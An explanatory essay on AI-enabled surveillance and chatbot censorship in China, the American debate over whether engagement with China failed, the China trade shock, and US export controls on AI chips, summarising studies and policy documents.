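Governments can use censorship to affect what people know and surveillance to deter them from acting on it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) distinguish three generations of repression: brute force, then propaganda and censorship, and now systems that monitor individuals and predict what they will do. They studied facial recognition, software that matches a face on camera to a name in a database, and asked whether it strengthens the Chinese government and whether the government's purchases improve the technology. The second question bears on Clinton's economic claim.

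The researchers first collected records of unrest and police purchases. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They also collected 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, which the Chinese Ministry of Finance publishes. By matching the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, they identified 28,023 contracts for public security. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

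They then compared quarterly purchases and unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. As in the research on income and democracy, they used fixed effects to remove lasting differences between places. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical departure from the average), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

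A booming city might still have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. Storms and rain affect whether people gather on a given day, but otherwise give the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way increased purchases even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The result held after the researchers accounted for local income and government revenue, which bad weather could also affect.

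The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. This suggests that local police forces were reorganising their work around the technology and had not bought it just to impress their superiors.

Whether facial recognition reduces protest is harder to establish. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, notes the researchers' own admission that they "cannot directly estimate the effect". Instead, they asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets does so less in places where the police already own more facial recognition. Leaving out the controls, their equation is:

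unrest(i, t) = β₁ × AI stock(i, t−1) + β₂ × weather(i, t) + β₃ × weather(i, t) × AI stock(i, t−1) + error

Here i is the prefecture, t is the quarter, and "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest. β₃ is how much the effect of weather changes with the stock of facial recognition. The researchers estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, favourable weather has an effect of 0.92. In a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation above average, the effect is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. Larger stocks of facial recognition and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

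Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that good city management explains both higher technology purchases and fewer protests.

This is the least certain part of the study. The estimate of β₃ is only marginally significant in two of its four versions, and the police did not acquire facial recognition at random. The unrest data come from news reports, which may miss protests, and police who are good at stopping protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news. The researchers reply that local unrest is generally not a target of media censorship, and that their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This is reassuring, but the first claim is somewhat at odds with the finding that censors in 2011 were deleting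 social media posts about this kind of event.

### Does repression hold back innovation?

The evidence on companies is stronger. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition companies that won their first government contract from a police force or other security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Companies in China must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count their products. Within two years of the contract, the companies had produced about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contract, these companies had not been growing faster than others.

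The likely reason is that a company working for the police can train its software on large amounts of street video that no private customer could supply, and can use what it learns in other products. Contracts from non-security agencies in the same places with unrest produced smaller gains in most versions of the comparison. Companies with security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, in a field where few Chinese companies exported.

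This is evidence against the word "inevitably" in Clinton's claim about innovation. In facial recognition, the government paid for innovation because it wanted control. But Beraja and colleagues deny that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI, or that AI is the main source of China's political stability. They counted software products, most of which were probably small improvements. They also could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew engineers and money away from other fields. Beraja told Dizikes that the study does not contradict the research linking democratic institutions to faster growth.

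Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because few technologies are so useful to the police and so dependent on data that the police hold. Repression gives a government no comparable reason to develop better cancer drugs. The data end in 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so they cannot show whether the same cycle applies to language models, which learn mostly from text.

### Exports of surveillance technology

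If China builds good surveillance tools at home, it can export them. President George H.W. Bush said that no country had found a way to import the world's goods while stopping foreign ideas at the border. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) point out in *China is exporting its AI surveillance state* that he said this when democracies led in technology, so the ideas he had in mind were American.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The two countries differed more in their customers. Among the 100 largest economies, the average strong democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones.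 The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones.

These averages could reflect wealth, since democracies tend to be richer and buy more of everything. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. The United States showed no such pattern. The result changed little when the researchers excluded American sales from the comparison between China and the rest of the world, so it is probably not caused by American companies hiding embarrassing deals.

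Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance systems from China in years of domestic unrest, and their elections became less fair and open around the same time. Beraja and colleagues see this as a sign that China may be exporting its surveillance state. But a ruler who has already decided to crush the opposition might buy cameras and weaken elections in the same year, in which case the cameras may have little effect of their own. Elections did not become less fair or open in the strong democracies that bought Chinese systems.

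### Political censorship in Chinese chatbots

If a search engine leaves out a page, a curious user may still find it elsewhere, but a chatbot writes the answer itself, so a user may never learn that anything is missing.

China began regulating chatbots early. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity or encourages the overthrow of the socialist system. As on social media, companies do the censoring under the state's rules. Before offering a service to the public, they must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

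Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%.

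Training on a censored internet does not seem enough to explain why Chinese models refuse more often. If it were, they would refuse much less often in English, but they refused only slightly less, and the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. Weak engineering is not a good explanation either, because the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. These results suggest deliberate compliance with the rules, but Pan and Xu caution that they observed the models only from outside and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

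How much a DeepSeek model censors can depend on the company's choices in training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, a general-purpose DeepSeek model, on 10,030 questions that tend to trigger censorship in R1, which the company released a month after V3. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Some censorship also happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit that used 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

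Anyone can download R1 and run it on their own computer, which removes filters of that kind but not the behavior the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to smaller models trained on its answers. A company in Brazil or Kenya that builds a product on such a model could unintentionally pass on Chinese censorship.

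American models are also subject to Chinese influence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking sites such as *People's Daily* would not remove most of them.

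To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American open model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models were also more favourable to China's leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them in a *Fortune* report on the study.

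The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, chatbots described the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their findings could have another explanation. But together, the findings are reason to doubt that an American chatbot will give people living under censorship an uncensored view of the world.

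### When technology helps citizens and when it helps the state

Clinton's claim about engineering has held up poorly in China, perhaps for a reason he could not easily have foreseen in 2000. Beijing controls a manageable number of companies and punishes those that fail to control their users, whereas he imagined a government chasing millions of messages. This works as long as people mainly use services that the government can fine or close. It works much less well on foreign services, which is why the Great Firewall matters so much. A poorer state with no strong internet companies of its own would struggle to copy the system.

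Censorship also depends on people not minding it much. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to bypass the block, then visited other forbidden sites for the first time. Chen and Yang cite this as evidence that demand for blocked websites can rise quickly. Morozov was right that most people go online for entertainment, but blocking that entertainment may make them curious about other things the government censors. The internet seems most likely to help citizens when the government has to block an open service they already use.

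The kind of technology also matters. Phones and social networks help people find each other, and Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which these technologies strengthened protest movements and populist parties. Facial recognition mainly helps whoever owns the cameras and the database of faces. Language models could support either freedom or control, depending on who trains them and under what rules. They can explain a banned subject plainly to anyone who asks, or mislead millions of people at once.

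The export data suggest that political institutions also affect the outcome. Courts, a free press and competitive elections can limit what the police do with a camera network, and a country without them has fewer ways to stop abuse. This is a problem for the optimistic view, because it means technology helps freedom most where people are already fairly free.

Access could still do more good than it has so far. American programmes spent heavily on helping people get past firewalls, but the Beijing experiment suggests that giving them a reason to do so is harder. As David Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed offering governments access to AI in exchange for political reform, an approach that does not depend on what their citizens choose to read.

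## The verdict that engagement failed

In its 2015 National Security Strategy, President Barack Obama's administration welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". Trump's administration rejected the thinking behind this welcome in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017). It wrote that earlier governments had assumed trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into "benign actors and trustworthy partners", and added, "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." The passage covers Russia as well as China, and the premise concerns how rivals treat the United States, not whether they become democracies.

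### How failure became the common view

In January 2018 the US trade representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", a statement that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) called remarkable. The most influential version of the verdict came a month later from two Democrats, Kurt Campbell, who had run East Asia policy at the State Department under Obama, and Ely Ratner, who had advised Vice President Biden. In *The China Reckoning*, Campbell and Ratner (2018) argued that American policy had long relied on China gradually liberalising and accepting the existing international system, and that China was moving further and further from this expectation. They wanted Washington to plan for China as it was and to concentrate on its own strength and its alliances, without trying to isolate or weaken China.

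Vice President Mike Pence was much harsher that October. In *On the Administration’s Policy toward China* (Pence, 2018), he said that Americans had "assumed that a free China was inevitable" after the Soviet Union collapsed. He conceded that Beijing had moved slowly towards greater liberty for a time, but said it had then made a "sharp U-turn". He also accused China of stealing American technology and meddling in American elections. Brookings' *Who was Mike Pence really addressing in his speech on China?* argues that he was speaking mainly to Americans, to prepare them for an adversarial policy. Some critics later called engagement America's "greatest foreign policy failure", according to WITA's *Matters of Record*.

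Democrats running for president agreed with much of this. *What Went Wrong?* (2020) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Americans had told themselves "a happy-face story that never fit with the facts". China specialists were less united than the politicians. At a Brookings debate (2018), the moderator reported that *Foreign Affairs* had asked several dozen specialists whether American and Chinese interests were incompatible, and that they had split almost evenly.

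*Foreign Affairs*, which had published Campbell and Ratner's article, printed six replies that summer, along with their response, in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018). In one reply, Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, agreed that engagement had failed but objected to the suggestion that everyone had been wrong. In the 1990s a few Pentagon analysts had warned that precision missiles could let China keep American forces out of the western Pacific, and in the following decade James Mann and others had pointed to growing repression. Friedberg thought Washington had ignored such warnings and spent too little on balancing China's power.

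Friedberg developed the argument in his 2022 book *Getting China Wrong*. He wrote that Washington had underestimated the "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" of the Communist Party, as quoted in *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review in The National Interest by the former intelligence officer Paul Heer. Yet he called engagement "a gamble rather than a blunder" and did not blame policymakers for trying it. This is a milder judgement than Pence's because it allows that engagement was a reasonable choice even though it failed.

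The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has made the most thorough case against the verdict, in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019). He points out that people who say engagement failed are usually making several claims at once: that it was meant to make China support an American-led order and did not, that it was meant to liberalise Chinese politics and did not, and, implicitly, that the United States would be better off if it had never tried. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

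### China and the American-led order

Johnston answers the claim about international order by arguing that no single order exists for China to accept or reject. States have built up different rules for different subjects, and some of these rules conflict. China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the central place of the United Nations. It invokes sovereignty to oppose the rules on how governments should treat their own citizens politically.

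Johnston puts trade in between. China's official tariffs are much lower than in the 1990s, but it remains the least open of the major economies. He cites OECD indicators of how easily goods pass through customs. Between 2015 and 2017, China improved on five of the 11 indicators and got worse on two. In services, barriers fell in eight of 22 sectors and rose in ten between 2014 and 2018, though most of the increases were small and the overall average fell slightly.

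Johnston judges engagement by its own standards, using Clinton's 1997 list of the arrangements it would draw China into. The list covered security partnerships, open trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that Chinese support has grown in every area except human rights, but he says little about security partnerships and gives specific judgements only on the other four. The 1997 baseline is also fairly low, because China had not yet joined many of these arrangements. The list leaves out the South China Sea, where Johnston calls China "an obvious outlier" for its legal claims and its use of military pressure.

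Two of the replies in *Foreign Affairs* support parts of his case. Thomas Christensen, a former State Department official, and Patricia Kim credited American diplomacy with persuading a reluctant China to help reduce violence in Sudan and to press Iran and North Korea to negotiate. Eric Li, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, argued that China had accepted the order of the UN Charter, which protects national sovereignty, but never a later version that let the United States and its allies attack countries without the Security Council's approval. But Li also wanted Washington to recognise China's "natural sphere of influence", which would be hard to reconcile with the sovereignty of China's neighbours.

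Campbell and Ratner answered that cooperation had been narrow and had rarely lasted once the two countries' interests diverged. They added that China had conceded more to Trump's threats than it often had during decades of respectful diplomacy. On this evidence, engagement brought China into international institutions, as Zoellick claimed in 2005, but was much less successful at changing what China wanted from them.

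### Social and political liberalisation

Johnston answers the claim about Chinese politics by distinguishing social from political liberalisation. He argues that American officials confidently expected social liberalisation, in which people would have more varied interests, want more choice in how they lived and expect more from their government. But they thought political liberalisation, meaning real gains in freedom of speech, the press and association, would depend on the Communist Party's own decisions and on continued outside pressure.

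He has plenty of evidence that they hedged. In 1997 Albright told senators that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Robert Kapp, who lobbied for PNTR as head of the US-China Business Council, testified in 2000 that it would not create a multi-party democracy or get anyone out of jail. Jeffrey Bader, one of Obama's senior advisers on Asia, recalled that changing China's political system was not among the administration's goals in the region. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to China, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington justified its policies in public by referring to values but formulated them according to national interests.

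The record is less clear than Johnston suggests. In early 1997 Clinton compared the growth of a "spirit of liberty" in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a prediction that Chinese people would put pressure on their government, not that democracy would follow. That is possible, but the comparison is odd if Clinton meant only pressure, since the East German government fell. Clinton used "inevitably" in his March 2000 speech too, which Johnston cites in a note without discussing the word. Johnston also stresses that Zoellick never called reform inevitable, but Zoellick did say that closed politics could not be permanent, which means much the same thing, though he gave no date.

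Johnston also argues that nobody can blame engagement for missing a goal that it "never took all that seriously". This defends the policy but reflects somewhat badly on the people who made it. If they believed that political reform needed outside pressure, they should have kept it up. Instead, PNTR ended the yearly review of China's trade status. The review may have been a poor tool, but little replaced it. Winston Lord, Clinton's former top diplomat for East Asia, later testified that Clinton had undermined the State Department's work on human rights for the sake of trade.

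### Incomes, repression and public opinion since 2000

China did become richer. According to the World Bank, its income per person, measured as economic output in current dollars, rose from about $960 in 2000 to about $13,300 in 2024. Nye, the Harvard political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon's East Asia strategy in 1994, recalled the theory that a growing middle class would demand more freedom as income approached $10,000. China passed that level around 2019. His example was South Korea, which held a free presidential election in 1987, when its income per person was about $3,500. That is nearly $10,000 in 2024 prices, so China's income per person is now higher than South Korea's was then.

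China's government has not become more liberal. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to assess each country's elections, civil liberties, courts and legislature, and combines their answers into a liberal democracy score from 0 to 1. China has scored below 0.1 every year since 2000 and scored about 0.04 in 2024. A score this close to zero has little room to fall, so it is a poor guide to how much repression has grown. Johnston, who also relied on V-Dem, added that some rights had deteriorated considerably under Xi Jinping and gave the mass internment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, as the clearest case.

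Nye thought it might take many more decades to test the theory properly, and Heer wrote that engagement had not failed but "just hasn't succeeded yet". They may yet be right, but a forecast with no deadline can never be proved wrong, and the officials who made policy in 2000 needed one that could guide them during their careers.

The evidence on public attitudes is more favorable to engagement. Johnston cites surveys in which educated young people in cities, people with experience of the outside world and employees of joint ventures with foreign companies tended to hold more liberal and less nationalistic views than other Chinese people. He concludes that officials were right about society. The surveys are consistent with that, but people who already held liberal views may have been more likely to travel or work for these ventures.

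More liberal attitudes have not obviously turned people against the government. In *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel reported that the share of Chinese people satisfied with the central government rose from 86% in 2003 to 93% in 2016. Some respondents were probably hiding their real opinions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with a list experiment, in which people read several statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half of them also sees a statement supporting the party. If the average count is 2.0 without this statement and 2.6 with it, about 60% of people agree with it, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Support for the party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly, but only 50% to 70% in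 the list experiments.

So there is probably far more discontent in China than ordinary surveys suggest, but the party still seems to have the support of at least half the population. This is roughly Mann's third scenario. It also fits the experiment in which Beijing students who read foreign news lost trust in the government but did not plan to protest.

### The China shock

Many Americans were disappointed with engagement for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. China's exports to the United States grew very quickly after the 1990s, and economists call the effect on American workers the China shock. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) measured it in *The China Syndrome* by comparing 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They calculated how exposed each area was to the growth in imports:

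exposure(i) = Σⱼ [L(i, j) ÷ L(j)] × [ΔM(j) ÷ L(i)]

Here L(i, j) is the number of workers in area i and industry j, L(j) is the number in that industry nationwide, L(i) is the number of workers in the area, and ΔM(j) is the growth in Chinese imports that compete with the industry. An area with 10% of the country's furniture workers is assigned 10% of the growth in furniture imports. The equation adds up these amounts across industries and divides the total by the area's workforce.

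American imports from China might also rise because American demand is rising, which would make the damage look smaller than it is. The economists therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's improvement as a manufacturer. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. A later paper by the three economists, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. That was more than the hundreds of thousands of lost jobs that George Becker, the steelworkers' leader, had predicted in 2000.

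Economists had expected workers to move to other jobs or other places fairly quickly. Many did neither, and the three economists found in 2021 that the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off.

Some of this would have happened without PNTR, because China was becoming a better manufacturer anyway. But *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, 2016) found that jobs fell most in the industries where Congress could have raised tariffs the most before PNTR. Before 2000, a vote against renewing China's trade status would have raised the average tariff by about 33 percentage points. Removing that risk harmed American workers, which Barshefsky's phrase "one-way concessions" left out.

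The country as a whole may still have gained. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro modelled the whole economy. They attributed a smaller loss, about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, to China and found that Americans benefited overall, partly because goods became cheaper. Christensen and Kim pointed out that American exports to China had grown faster than imports from China since 2001. But exports had started from a much lower level, and the trade deficit still widened from $162 billion when Zoellick spoke to $375 billion in 2017.

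A democratic China with the same factories would have put the same furniture workers out of work. Trade policy or more help for the places that lost their industries could have reduced the harm.

### What would have happened without engagement

Johnston thinks critics who call engagement a mistake should explain what would have happened without it. They usually assume that the United States would have started to balance or contain China about twenty years earlier and would now be more secure. Johnston describes a darker possibility in which the Communist Party still rules a nuclear-armed China that is shut out of world markets, has little contact with foreigners and has mobilised its society against the United States. Such a China might have put more pressure on Taiwan and helped North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programmes. Americans would also have gone without the benefits of trade.

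This is a useful challenge, but his alternative is as speculative as the one he criticises. Some of the good behaviour he fears losing began before Clinton's policy. Roy notes that China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992 because its leaders had come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened their own interests. China also wanted foreign investment for its own reasons and was going to join the WTO whatever Congress decided. The United States could not have isolated China by itself, and Nye recalled that in 1994 containment had no support in the region or elsewhere.

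Washington could have chosen a policy between full engagement and isolation. Friedberg thinks the United States and its allies could have used their leverage more forcefully and tried to slow the growth of China's power. Heer doubts that this differs much from containment. The difference seems real, though, because a government can screen investments and restrict sales of sensitive technology while most trade continues. Nye replied that the Clinton administration had hedged by reviving the alliance with Japan, which the two governments reaffirmed in 1996. He and Friedberg disagree largely about whether that hedge was enough, and the answer depends on how dangerous China has become.

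In ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a 'Reckoning'?*, one contributor also objected that disappointment with China amounts to an American failure only if the United States had the power to decide how China would turn out. Campbell and Ratner broadly accept that the United States lacks this power, and this is one of their reasons for wanting a different policy.

### Why the experts changed their minds

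Engagement had survived years of fast Chinese growth, the jailing of dissidents and two military crises before 2017. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1996, and in 2001 it held 24 American airmen after a collision between military planes near Hainan Island. *The End of Engagement*, a working paper by the sociologist David McCourt, tries to explain why the policy collapsed when it did, drawing on interviews with 108 American China specialists.

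McCourt argues that engagement was a network of people as well as a policy. Specialists moved between universities, research institutes and government, and many had built their careers on good relations with China. Trump's election cut off the network's access to the White House. He brought in critics of China such as Peter Navarro, an economist whom few of the established specialists respected. This encouraged military and intelligence officials who had long held similar views to express them. One former policymaker told McCourt that such people had "been on a leash". A retired intelligence officer recalled that the engagers had mocked people like him for not speaking Chinese.

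The engagers then split. In February 2017 a group of prominent specialists published a fairly moderate report calling for a firmer policy, and six participants declined to sign it. Two years later the group issued a starker report, and some of the original members refused to take part. McCourt's interviewees also saw a political motive in *The China Reckoning*, which gave Democrats a tough position on China distinct from Trump's. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether Campbell and Ratner were right.

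In his 2024 book, also called *The End of Engagement*, McCourt extended the research to about 170 interviews and compared the China specialists with the smaller, less divided group that studies Russia. Messingschlager, reviewing the book, warns that relying on interviews with experts may exaggerate how much experts matter. The Russia Matters reviewer doubts that the book will persuade readers who think American policy changed because China became more threatening (*Understanding Paradigm Shifts in US Foreign Policy*, 2025).

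In *Breaking the Engagement*, the China scholar David Shambaugh argues that the reasons for engagement disappeared as China became more repressive at home and more assertive abroad after Xi took power in 2012, according to Sergeant's (2025) summary in *Book Review*. Friedberg instead sees Xi as pursuing his predecessors' aims more boldly. If Friedberg is right, Washington should have seen the problem much earlier. Christensen and Kim reply that in 2007 even well-placed members of the Communist Party did not foresee what the next decade would bring.

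Xi's conduct explains why so many specialists were ready to change their minds, but not why American policy took about five years to change. McCourt's account helps explain the delay, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation, because Obama's defence secretary, Ashton Carter, was already describing a new era of great power competition in May 2016, and Biden kept Trump's tariffs after taking office in 2021. Biden also gave Campbell and Ratner senior posts dealing with China.

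## Export controls meant to keep China behind

When Campbell and Ratner criticised engagement in 2018, they advised against trying to weaken China. The Biden administration, which they later joined, did not follow that advice in its policy on advanced chips. That policy was denial, which means keeping China behind by withholding AI chips and the machines that make them.

Earlier American controls had a more modest aim. Officials generally let companies sell China older technology as long as the United States had something better. Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, firms across the chip supply chain could sell China a range of products and services. These sales brought in revenue but also helped China develop some competitive abilities.

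In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

The difference between these aims grows over time. Suppose chipmakers release a new generation every two years. If China can always buy chips that are two generations old, it stays about four years behind, and the best chip it can buy keeps improving. If Washington instead sets a fixed limit, the gap widens with every new generation unless China learns to make better chips itself. BIS set a fixed limit in October 2022 and kept the main threshold when it revised the rules a year later.

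Sullivan's confidence came partly from the technology controls that the United States and its allies had put on Russia earlier that year. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and he concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Russia is a poor guide to China, though, because China has a large chip industry and can more easily replace what it can no longer buy. China is also a far bigger customer, so suppliers lose more by cutting it off.

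The administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence," meaning that it would restrict only a few technologies, but strictly. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the Sullivan doctrine and describes the rules of October 2022 as its debut. American companies would lose sales of their most advanced chips to China but could keep selling the others. However, a chip just below the limit is almost as useful as one just above it, so officials who want the controls to work will always have a reason to restrict more chips.

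### Trade ties as a means of coercion

Supporters of engagement had expected trade to make China more cooperative, partly because both countries would lose if they cut ties. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that governments can also use economic ties to coerce each other. They were responding to a liberal view of globalisation, in which trade and communication spread power among so many companies and countries that no single government can control them.

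Farrell and Newman argued that many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few points have far more connections than the rest. Banks join the payment messaging system SWIFT, for example, because other banks already use it. A government can exploit such a network if it has legal authority over the central points and the domestic institutions and norms to use that authority. It can then watch what passes through those points (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the argument on SWIFT and the internet. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. On the internet, the United States was much better placed to collect information than to cut anyone off.

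The chip industry seems to meet both conditions. Nearly all advanced factories use American tools, and the foreign direct product rule lets BIS control exports of the chips they make. But a bank loses its access on the day SWIFT disconnects it, whereas a chip that has already reached China keeps working for years, so Chinese companies can prepare for controls by stockpiling chips.

The controls also differ in purpose from weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network to "gain a bargaining advantage over others". Bargaining requires an offer to stop, but Sullivan did not propose to restore China's access to advanced chips if Beijing changed its behaviour, because the aim was to preserve the American lead. China therefore had little to gain by giving in and a strong reason to replace American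 suppliers. Farrell and Newman had themselves warned that governments might overuse these tools and that their targets might find ways to respond.

### ZTE and Huawei

The first Trump administration showed how dependent Chinese companies were on American suppliers. In April 2018 BIS barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and soon halted most of its business. Trump then let BIS lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. This was coercion in Drezner's sense, since ZTE could get its suppliers back by meeting American demands.

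Huawei was a harder target because it designed many of its own chips. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. BIS closed that route in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. In December 2020, it also listed SMIC, the most likely Chinese replacement for TSMC. The administration also persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

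These steps seriously harmed Huawei but did not restrict most of the Chinese AI industry. Companies not on the list, such as Alibaba and Tencent, could still order as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could afford.

### The rules of October 2022

BIS set out its case for countrywide controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Earlier controls on support for weapons programmes generally applied only if an American knew the work would contribute to one. BIS thought China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, had made this too hard to know. BIS therefore restricted the technology for almost every buyer in China.

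Under the rules, exporters needed a licence for AI chips above a certain performance level, and BIS would refuse applications by default. They also needed a licence for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, such as processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help those factories, even if they supplied nothing American. BIS reviewed applications case by case when the factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries.

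BIS acted without US allies and gave industry almost no warning. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts. But because the United States acted alone, Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling some tools that their American competitors could not. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch licence requirement in September, according to Caixin Global (2025).

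### How BIS measures a chip

The 2022 rules applied to a chip only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the second threshold because chips with slow links seemed less useful for training large models.

The score is what BIS has called total processing performance (TPP) since 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the full formula:

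TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length = trillions of operations per second × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Many AI chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score for both. A chip reaches 4,800 at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

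Nvidia (2021) lists the A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The A100's TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the limit.

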